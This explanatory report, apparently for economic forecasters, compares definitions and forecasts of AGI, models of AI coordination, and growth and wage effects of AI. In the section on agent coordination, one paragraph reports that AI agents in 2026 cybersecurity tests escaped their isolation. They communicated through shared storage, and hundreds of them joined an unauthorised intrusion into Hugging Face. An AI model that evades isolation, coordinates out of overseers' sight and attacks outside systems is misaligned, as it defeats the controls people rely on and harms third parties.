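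Copies may also make the same mistakes. If 11 people each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 92% of the time. If 11 equally accurate copies of a model all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, no better than one copy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. In its formula, a number called β describes how that count changes as the team grows. When β is close to zero, further agents soon add almost nothing, but when it is positive, they still help.

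A deeper worry is that AI might not form new concepts. Developers train models mainly on human writing, which already contains the concepts people have found useful. Much scientific progress consists of drawing new concepts from raw observations, and Genewein and colleagues call AI's possible limit here an "abstraction barrier". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an "Einstein Test" for this kind of originality (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). To pass, an AI that knew only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity, which a million average physics graduates might not manage.

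Defenders of matching have two good replies. The first is that ordinary work makes extraordinary work possible. Genewein and colleagues illustrate the benefits of specialisation with Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm for a living. The second is that much research is ordinary. They argue that even AI no better than people at AI research would plausibly speed it up, because developers could run many more AI researchers at higher speed.

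The disagreement is about whether progress in a field depends more on the total amount of research or on rare insights, and the answer probably differs between fields. Most paid work needs neither. Payroll, contracts and tax returns, for example, have to be correct, but firms gain little from doing them exceptionally well. A forecast of a large one-off rise in output can therefore assume only that AI matches people. A forecast of permanently faster growth should also include either an explanation of why large numbers of average researchers would keep producing new ideas or the assumption that AI exceeds people.

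### Competence and coordination

Whether a million copies of an AI are worth a million workers depends on how well the copies work together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) presents an economic model of this question that separates competence (skill at tasks such as coding or writing) from coordination (the ability to work productively with others).

The example has 14 people. Six coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers have the reverse. Two coordinators have a skill of 1 at both tasks but score 0.97 for coordination, compared with 0.75 for the coders and writers.

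A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills at the two tasks. With average skills a and b:

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so one weak skill keeps competence low. A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each has an average skill of 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5. Imas and colleagues use the term "mosaic intelligence" for this gain, which comes entirely from combining people who are good at different things.

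Output per worker also depends on the number of workers, m, and their average coordination, c:

Output per worker = L × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the cost of keeping everyone informed and working towards the same goal. As long as c is below 1, this cost grows with the firm and eventually outweighs the gain. Output per worker is highest at the following size:

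Best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

For coders and writers, whose coordination is 0.75, the best firm size is 6 workers. The best size rises to 34 when coordination is 0.95 and to 174 when it is 0.99. Above 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

Competence does not appear in the formula for the firm's best size, so if every worker becomes twice as competent, the firm produces twice as much but its best size stays the same. Exceeding humans at tasks therefore has a different effect in this model from exceeding them at coordination.

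Before AI arrives, the coders and writers earn 4.15 each and the coordinators 2.41. The coordinators would earn only 0.70 working alone, and any test of individual skill would rank them last. Their pay comes from making everyone else more productive.

### What happens to wages and jobs in the model

In the example, AI is a single model that firms can copy without limit, at a cost of 1 per copy. Firms sell in a large market, which can absorb almost any amount of output, and a niche market, where demand runs out at 200 units. Imas and colleagues then compare four kinds of AI.

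Minimal AGI matches the average individual, with a skill of 1.69 at both tasks and coordination of 0.78. Firms that use only AI work best with about seven copies, each producing 4.9 units. A member of the best human team, where people have different skills, produces 13. Everyone keeps a job, but the extra supply lowers the price of output from 0.30 to 0.20, and wages fall too. Wages for specialists (the coders and writers) fall 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90, and wages for coordinators fall 46%, from 2.41 to 1.30.

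"Supercompetent" AI has a skill of 12 at both tasks, higher than any person's, but its coordination is unchanged. Each copy now produces 35 units, and the best size for an AI firm is still about seven. The specialists move to the niche market and work in human teams. The coordinators join AI firms, where better coordination is valuable because each copy produces so much. The coordinators now earn more than the specialists (0.48 against 0.39), although both groups earn far less than before.

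With "supercooperative" AI, task skill is back at the average human level of 1.69, but coordination rises to 1.60. One giant AI firm supplies the large market, although each copy is no better at coding or writing than the average person. All the specialists still work in the niche market. Only about half of the coordinators' labour is used, because AI can now do the coordination that made them valuable.

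ASI in this model outperforms every person at both tasks and at coordination. A giant AI firm again supplies the large market, and both coordinators are unemployed. The specialists keep their jobs in the niche market because their pay has fallen far enough for them to compete with AI.

| | No AI | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent | Supercooperative | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI skill at each task | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
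| AI coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Best size of an AI firm | – | 7 | 7 | No limit | No limit |
| Specialist wage | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Coordinator wage | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Specialists employed, of 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coordinators employed, of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.97 | 0 |

The 0.25 for unemployed coordinators is their "outside option", the value to them of not working in these firms, rather than a wage anyone pays.

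These numbers come from an illustrative model, and Imas and colleagues repeatedly say that they are not forecasts. They chose the 14 people, the skill scores and the demand for output to make the mechanism easy to see, and they describe the output formula as a little ad hoc. This example alone doesn't justify forecasting a 30% fall in wages.

The model measures wages against the price of running one AI copy, but AI also makes the industry's output cheaper. A specialist's wage buys slightly more of that output with minimal AGI (14.4 units) than without AI (13.8 units), while a coordinator's wage buys less (6.4 units, down from 8.0). Measured against rent, or anything else that AI does not make cheaper, wages fall by 30% for specialists and 46% for coordinators.

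The employment figures depend heavily on the outside option. Imas and colleagues also try an outside option of 1, which is higher than every wage in the last three columns, so people would turn those jobs down. In one of these runs, AI has a skill of 4 at both tasks and its coordination gradually improves from 0.80. All 12 specialists have jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI firms become cheaper than human firms and all 12 lose their jobs at once. In another run, AI improves at tasks within firms that employ both people and AI, and specialist employment falls gradually from 4.6 to zero.

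The human advantage under minimal AGI also depends on there being only one AI model. If firms could run one model with the coders' skills and another with the writers', a balanced AI team would have a competence of 5, the same as a human team. At the coders' and writers' level of coordination, each copy would produce 13.8 units instead of 4.9. Developers already adapt models to particular kinds of work, so the human advantage could be short-lived.

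Shane Legg co-wrote both *Organizing Intelligence* and *From AGI to ASI*, but the papers use "ASI" for different levels of capability. The example in *Organizing Intelligence* uses it for AI that beats every individual, while Genewein and colleagues require it to beat tens of thousands of experts working together. A forecaster who treats the two meanings as the same would overstate how much the wage figures apply to the stronger kind of ASI. Imas and colleagues say that their result describes AI around the threshold and that they do not consider what happens to jobs if it improves further.

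### Uneven skill

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mathematicians had tried and failed since 1859 to prove this conjecture about prime numbers, one of the hardest reasoning problems there is. The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

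A model that excels at reasoning may not excel at a job. A computer can check every step of a proof, but it cannot check a negotiation or a hiring decision in the same way. AGI Society collected the scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (a test for AI agents). The tests differ in difficulty, so these percentages do not measure how far the model is from human level. ARC Prize directly compared Astra with people on its puzzles, and Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

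Imas and colleagues cite earlier research-engineering tests in which AI scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high on projects of 32 to 48 hours. They also cite tests in banking, consulting, law and medicine, where models scored 67% on self-contained questions and 24% on work with many steps. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested, so the scores are out of date. The results are more useful as evidence that a model's score on short tasks can greatly overstate its value on long ones.

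A calculation shows how much a single weakness can matter. Suppose a job has five equally important tasks, and AI is twice as good as a person at four of them but only 20% as good at the fifth. On average it performs at 164% of the human level. If the tasks depend on each other as the two skills do in *Organizing Intelligence*, the harmonic mean gives its performance at the whole job:

5 / (4/2 + 1/0.2) = 0.71

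The AI does the job 71% as well as a person. Making it ten times as good as a person at its four strong tasks raises this only to 93%. Leaving those four tasks at their original level and improving the weak task from 20% to 40% of the human level raises its overall performance to 111%. Progress in mathematics is therefore little help in predicting when AI will match people at a job, unless mathematics is the weak task.

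### How well AI agents work together

Copies of one model have so far coordinated poorly, even though they would seem to have an advantage over people in working together because they can share complete files and notes and have no careers to protect. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord (2026) that the output of a team of agents grows in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. The power would have to exceed 1 for AI to be supercooperative. At the estimated values, ten times as many agents produce 3 to 4.8 times as much, and a hundred times as many produce 9 to 23 times as much.

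The argument that matching is enough therefore depends on whether the copies can work separately. A thousandfold increase in copies multiplies output by a thousand if they do separate jobs, such as preparing tax returns for different people, but by only 28 to 110 if they have to work on one project. Imas and colleagues note that these estimates leave out speed. A team that finishes in a day instead of a month can be worth far more even if it produces the same thing.

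Adding agents can even make results worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance first rose with the number of agents and then fell. The accuracy of one older model, Llama-3.1-70B, on algebra and logic questions was 27% lower with eight agents than with one. Doubling the number of agents also quadrupled the amount of text they had to process.

How people organise the agents also matters. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern of early gains and later diminishing returns in its experiments, but the results suggest that organising agents in a more structured way can limit coordination overhead. Better software around the models may therefore remove some of the weakness without any improvement in the models themselves.

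During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and developed false beliefs about how the testers were grading them. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, because the agents did not do their assigned work. But it also shows that hundreds of agents can organise themselves around a common aim, so it is risky to assume that coordination will stay poor.

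Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier. He attributed the rest to single agents that could work on a problem for a long time.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

People who agree about what current AI can do still disagree about whether it is AGI, largely because they compare it with different people and weigh its weaknesses differently.

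Four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argue in an essay in *Nature* that AGI is here. According to Johnson's summary in an article for the university, they judge AI against an individual person. They argue that it would be unfair to require perfection from AI, because no one knows everything or can do every job, and people misremember and make confident mistakes. Chen says that critics often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

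The four scholars describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in a test in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The scholars conclude that current models have reached both levels. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which they do not require for general intelligence because very few people achieve them. AI is evidently not completing these levels in order, since the Riemann proof arguably reaches the highest level in mathematics while AI still struggles with some work that an experienced office manager finds routine.

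Forrester, a research and consulting firm, also concludes that AGI is here in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It applies a definition it published in August 2025, which requires AI to teach itself, build tools and collaborate. Forrester finds that GPT-6 Astra builds tools well but forgets what it has learned when a session ends, and that it is weakest at collaboration. Forrester's "competent" stage covers AI that works within a specific domain under close supervision. In economic terms, such AI is still close to a tool, because the number of supervisors limits how much of it a firm can use.

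Jensen Huang's claim is weaker evidence than either of these. His September 2026 announcement of AGI was his second that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Nvidia, his company, also gains directly from the excitement. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). Forrester reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

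Marcus prefers a test of ten very different tasks that he designed with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher. Success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's analysts object that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Chen makes the same complaint about critics in general.

Todd gives the main economic argument against calling current AI AGI. Writing in early 2026, he agreed that models were superhuman at some tasks but found them worse than almost all people at others, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, dealing with someone trying to cheat them, and learning from more than about a week of experience. Newer models have surely narrowed some of these gaps. But his argument does not depend on these examples, because an employer who needs every part of a job done cannot hire an AI that can't do one of them. Hassabis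 also implies that AGI has not arrived, since he expects it within two to three years.

Todd also objects that announcing AGI early makes the idea seem less important. If people are told that AGI is already here, and life has hardly changed, they may conclude that it was never a big deal and be unprepared for AI that can do nearly everything.

The San Diego standard is reasonable for deciding whether a machine is intelligent. Chen and his colleagues set aside speed, efficiency and profitability, which they regard as possible results of intelligence rather than part of it. A growth forecast depends on all three, and on whether AI can do whole jobs as well as the skilled people who hold them now, so Todd's standard is better for economics. A forecaster who accepts the San Diego standard has to treat AGI as something that existed by early 2026, and can't use its arrival as the reason for growth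 to jump in 2030.

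## Check what event the date refers to

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the year was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though the two questions seem to be about the same event.

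### The 69-year gap

In the survey, the earlier date is for high-level machine intelligence and the later date is for full automation of labour. Both definitions require machines to work unaided and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Because of that instruction, the 69 years are not an estimate of how long firms take to adopt AI. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the wording of the question rules out that reading.

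The gap is hard to explain because a job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it, but suggest some possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some people may also have ignored the instruction about adoption, or thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations.

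The gap also appeared in earlier rounds. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, full automation of labour was forecast to be 122 years away, 77 years later than high-level machine intelligence. In the 2022 round, the gap was 104 years.

Even the date for a single event depends on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and asked the other half for the chance within a fixed number of years. High-level machine intelligence reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first group's answers and after 34 years in the second group's. The published date of 2047 combines both groups and is the year in which the average of all respondents' probabilities passes 50%, so it may not be the date a typical researcher would give.

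Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the answers and found that the task result had been reported far more widely than the occupation result. He combined the two and used the median respondent, which gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He recommends quoting two points on this curve instead of a single year because respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of them put the chance of automation by 2048 at between 1% and 60%.

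Combining the questions stops a forecaster from picking whichever date suits the argument. But if respondents had a different event in mind for each question, the combined date of 2073 isn't a forecast for either event.

### Newer surveys

Some answers in the 2023 survey are now badly out of date. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Alpöge and Claude found a proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. This is weak evidence about the survey's date for wiring a new house (17 years), which high-level machine intelligence must also be able to do.

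Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon". She was replying to a forum post by AlexChalk, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey.

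The LEAP panel of experts and skilled forecasters is a smaller and newer source, with answers collected between April and May 2026. Lee reports a median date of 2050 for the panel's demanding version of AGI, which must outperform leading experts at most non-physical work. That is three years later than the 2023 survey's date for tasks, but different people were forecasting a different event, so the later date does not mean that experts have become more cautious.

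Surveys can also define the abbreviation HLMI differently. In Grace's survey, it covers every task. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used it for machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, with no condition on cost. Sarma and colleagues quote an even looser definition, in which machines do most professions as well as a typical human.

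### The forecasts of late 2026

Forecasts from the people who follow AI most closely are now much earlier than those from surveys. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives new dates from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. The group expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning that an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ a team of the best human researchers working without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

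Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI only has to match an average person. In October, Demis Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years, but he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has to define its event in more detail so that somebody can decide when it has happened. Its best-known question is when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested and publicly announced". To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against skilled questioners, assemble a complicated model car, and score highly on a set of exam questions and a set of programming problems. In 2020 the site's median date for AGI was about 2070, and in early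 2026 it was about 2033, according to Sarma and colleagues.

At the other extreme, the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee points out that the report grades its own predictions every year, and asks how anyone will grade this one.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
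| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a robotic one | Median about 2033 |
| LEAP panel, spring 2026 | AI beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
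| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | AI matches an average person | Over 50% before 2028 |

### Which disagreements remain

Some of these differences arise because the forecasts date different events. Legg's and Hassabis's dates are a year or two apart, which is about what one would expect if matching an average person is easier than covering the full range of human abilities. Legg's date is also compatible with the LEAP panel's, since AI could match an average person in 2027 and take much longer to beat the top tenth of experts. Lifland and colleagues' date differs from the 2023 survey's partly because their AI that beats top experts can do all white-collar work, while the survey's high-level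 machine intelligence must also do physical work such as laying bricks.

The disagreement between Lifland and colleagues and the LEAP panel grows once their definitions are compared. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is harder to build than AI that beats the top 10% on nine tasks in ten, yet Lifland and colleagues give the harder one roughly even odds of arriving by a date more than 20 years before the panel's median. The panel's cost limit cannot explain much of this gap. If the cost of a given piece of AI work keeps falling by three-quarters a year, AI that is a thousand times too expensive would meet the limit in about five years.

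New evidence may explain some of it, because the panel answered in the spring and Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on a later report. In that report, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

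Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect AGI to take decades often accept that AI will soon do AI research, but they think obstacles such as the difficulty of collecting data will delay progress in other fields. METR's report does not address progress in those fields. The distinction matters a great deal to economists because AI that replaces AI researchers directly affects one small occupation, while AI that beats experts at everything affects all office work.

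### Capability, deployment and transformation

A forecast can be clear about what AI will be able to do and still leave out whether anyone will be using it. Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AGI into three stages:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** the ability is part of widely used products or ways of working.
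- **Transformation:** the effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states are large enough to measure.

AI researchers mostly forecast when AI will reach a given capability, while economists mostly forecast when it will transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both predictions could be right.

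A growth model needs the date of deployment, since a system that nobody outside the laboratory can use adds almost nothing to the wider economy. Using the date of transformation as an input would make the forecast circular, because transformation is what the model is supposed to predict. But every event in the table above is the achievement of a capability. Even the Metaculus question, which requires a public announcement, can be settled before any firm has bought the system.

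Economists sometimes treat the forecast date for a set of capabilities as the date when AI could do people's jobs. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, describes AGI as the point at which AI becomes a "drop-in worker" that firms can deploy broadly. For the date, it shows the Metaculus forecast, whose criteria include assembling a model car and passing exams. Meeting those criteria would not show that a system could take over somebody's job.

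The note handles adoption better. At a workshop in December 2025, participants worked through two five-year scenarios with the same rapid progress in AI. In the baseline, regulation, infrastructure and the way firms are organised slow adoption. In the other scenario, AI spreads quickly through services and industry, and more people lose their jobs early on. Because only the speed of adoption differs, a reader can see its effect.

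There is good evidence for both long and short delays. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around one. Barhoumi and colleagues report that compliance work, managers' caution and doubts about reliability still held firms back even though the price of using some leading models had fallen by more than 99%. So a low price alone is not a good reason to assume a short delay.

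### An example: GDP in 2035

Suppose a finance ministry wants to know how likely AGI is to affect GDP in 2035. If deployment always takes a fixed number of years, the calculation is simple:

Chance that AGI is in use by 2035 = chance that the capability exists by (2035 − delay)

For the capability, the ministry could start with the 2023 survey's estimates for high-level machine intelligence: a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047. Probabilities for the other years lie on straight lines between these points. For comparison, the table also includes an invented distribution with much earlier dates: 50% by the end of 2027 (the middle of the range from Lifland and colleagues), 75% by 2030 and 90% by 2035.

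| Deployment delay | Capability must exist by | Chance with the 2023 survey | Chance with early dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2035 | 27.5% | 90% |
| 5 years | 2030 | 17.5% | 75% |
| 15 years | 2020 | 0% | 0% |

If AGI takes 15 years to affect GDP after it is developed, it cannot affect GDP in 2035, because it would have to have existed by 2020. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive next year and someone who expects it in 2100 should then make the same GDP forecast for 2035, apart from the effects of weaker AI.

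The survey column needs correcting because it includes probability for years that have already passed. The same straight lines give about a 7.5% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the end of 2026. It has not arrived, so the ministry should remove that 7.5% and rescale the rest, which lowers the 27.5% to about 22% and the 17.5% to about 11%.

The ministry will not know the delay. If it thinks delays of 0, 5 and 15 years are equally likely, it can average the three rows, which gives 15% for the uncorrected survey and 55% for the early dates.

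A delay also reduces the size of any effect that does occur. Suppose the capability arrives at the end of 2027 and, once in use, raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. With no delay, the economy has eight years of faster growth by the end of 2035 and is 83% larger than it would have been. With a five-year delay, it has three years of faster growth and is 25% larger. In the column with early dates, the five-year delay reduces the chance of an effect by only a sixth, but here it reduces the size by more than two-thirds, so a ministry that looked only at the probabilities would underestimate how much the delay matters.

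A fixed delay is a simplification. Some firms will use AGI as soon as they can buy it and others will take decades, so the effect would build up gradually. The delay may also depend on when AGI arrives, since by 2035 firms would have ten more years' experience of using AI than they have now.

### Whether the dates are too unreliable to use

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that the capability dates are too unreliable to use in any calculation, and there is plenty of evidence for that view. Changing the form of a question doubled the forecast time to high-level machine intelligence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that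 their dates had hardly changed, but by November the dates had changed a great deal.

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main forecasting methods and found serious weaknesses in each:

- Surveys depend on wording, and in a small set of past predictions, experts tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever anyone asked. The 2023 survey's 2047 and the LEAP panel's 2050 were both 24 years away.
- Prediction sites need an event that somebody can check, which is usually narrower and easier than AGI, so their dates are probably too early.
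- Some models estimate when developers will have as much computing power as a human brain, but estimates for the brain differ by orders of magnitude.
- Trends can be measured well. The length of software task that AI can finish half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. But a trend gives no warning of a breakthrough or a plateau.

Forecasts from all four methods have moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues regard this shared shift as a stronger signal than a shift in any one of them. The signal is probably weaker than it looks, because forecasters read each other's work and react to the same new models.

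Track records don't settle which AGI dates to believe. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. Todd found that company leaders' predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months. These results are more useful for forecasting next year's models than for dating AGI, because people who expected AGI-like systems by 2030 did about as well on predictions for 2025 as people who expected them later (Epoch AI, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*).

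Sarma and colleagues reply that governments can still use forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments can treat early AGI the same way. They can choose plausible dates that would have serious consequences, work out what they would do in each case, and decide in advance what evidence would make them change course. One suggested trigger is AI that can complete, without help, software projects lasting several weeks.

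This is a good answer for contingency planning, but it only partly helps someone who has to publish a single GDP figure. That person still has to weight each scenario, and the weights are as uncertain as the dates. Finding out which uncertainties matter does help. In the 2035 example, a ministry that is confident of a 15-year delay can ignore the argument about AGI dates. If it expects a five-year delay, it needs to know whether AGI will arrive before or after 2030, which is where the forecasts disagree most.

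## Work out growth and wages if AI can do all work

After choosing a definition and a date, a forecaster needs a growth model. The easiest model to build assumes that AI can do every job. Cunningham makes this assumption in *Taking AGI Literally*, which defines "AGI" as AI that can do every task any person can do, using robots for physical tasks.

### AI as added labour

Cunningham starts from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how an economy turns inputs into output:

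Y = Z × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and Z is the level of technology. The exponent on L, two-thirds, is the share of income that workers receive. If L doubles and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59%. Cunningham puts the rise at one-third, which is too low and is capital's share of income rather than labour's.

He then supposes that there are 100 million AI workers, all in the United States, and that their number doubles every year. About 170 million people work or look for work there. Capital and technology stay fixed in the table.

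| | Workers, human and AI (millions) | Rise in output since the row above | Pay per worker (before AI = 100) | People's share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 170 | – | 100 | 67% |
| AI arrives | 270 | 36% | 86 | 42% |
| One year later | 370 | 23% | 77 | 31% |
| Two years later | 570 | 33% | 67 | 20% |
| Three years later | 970 | 43% | 56 | 12% |

Output more than triples, but each person's pay falls by 44% because so many more workers share the same buildings and machines. The AI workers' pay goes to their owners.

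The figure of 100 million is roughly the number of AI chips, in Nvidia H100 equivalents, that Cunningham expects in 2030, so he assumes that one chip can do one person's work. An H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second, while Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain. On those estimates, 100 million chips could replace 100,000 to 10 million people. With 10 million AI workers at the start, output would grow by 4%, 7% and 12% in the three years after they arrive. But if their number does double every year, starting with a tenth as many would delay this growth by only 3.3 years.

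Capital would grow too, because a machine is worth more when there are more workers to use it. Cunningham expects capital to catch up "pretty soon", after which output would roughly double every year. In rich countries, buildings and machines are worth about three years of output, so doubling them in the first year would take three times that year's output. Even in the last row of the table, doubling them would take almost a full year's output.

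Firms can already hire cheap remote workers abroad but don't hire very many, which is one reason to doubt that extra labour is so valuable. Cunningham used to make this argument at OpenAI. He now thinks demand is low because of the quality of that labour, since many people do highly paid jobs over the internet. His reply works for AI that can do every job, including the highly paid ones, but is weaker for AI that only matches an average person.

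### AI that produces ideas

AI could also raise growth by doing research. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* gives the example of the Python programming language. An economy that doubles its workers and machines should at least double its output, since it can build a copy of every factory. The extra workers also produce new ideas, which every factory can use, so output more than doubles.

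The number of people limits growth today, because a richer country can't simply produce more researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that AI would remove this limit, because its owners could spend extra output on more AI workers.

Economists describe research with an idea production function. Restrepo uses this form:

Growth rate of Z = R × Z^(−β)

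Z is again the level of technology, R is research effort by people and AI together, and β is a positive number that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When Z doubles, keeping technology growing at the same rate takes 2^β times as much research, or 32 times as much if β is 5.

Steady growth in technology therefore requires research effort to keep growing. In the long run, technology's growth rate equals the growth rate of research effort, R, divided by β. With β at 5, research effort that grows by 5% a year improves technology by 1% a year, which is close to what rich countries have experienced.

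Cunningham applies this rule to research labour that grows by 100% a year instead of 5%, and concludes that technology would improve 20 times as fast, which would be 20% a year in this example. But the rule is inaccurate for such large percentages. If research effort doubles every year, technology improves by a factor of 2^(1/5), or 15%, a year. It would also take time to reach that rate, with technology improving by about 2% a year after one year, 5.5% after three years and 10% after five.

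Growth of 15% is very fast, but it is steady. For growth to keep accelerating, better technology has to raise output, the extra output has to pay for more computers, and the computers have to do more research. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones described this possibility in 2019. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive a condition for it, which in the notation used above is:

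r > β × (1 − p)

Here r is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and p is the share of production tasks. If capital, including computers, grows by 1%, research effort rises by r% but output rises by only p%. For output to keep pace with capital, technology has to improve by (1 − p)%, which makes ideas harder to find by β × (1 − p)%. Growth speeds up if r is greater than β × (1 − p).

With β at 5 and half of research automated, AI would have to do more than 90% of production tasks for growth to accelerate. If AI can do all production, p is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so growth accelerates no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. This result assumes that people save a constant share of output and that capital doesn't wear out. It also leaves out land, minerals and energy, which Korinek and Suh expect to limit growth eventually.

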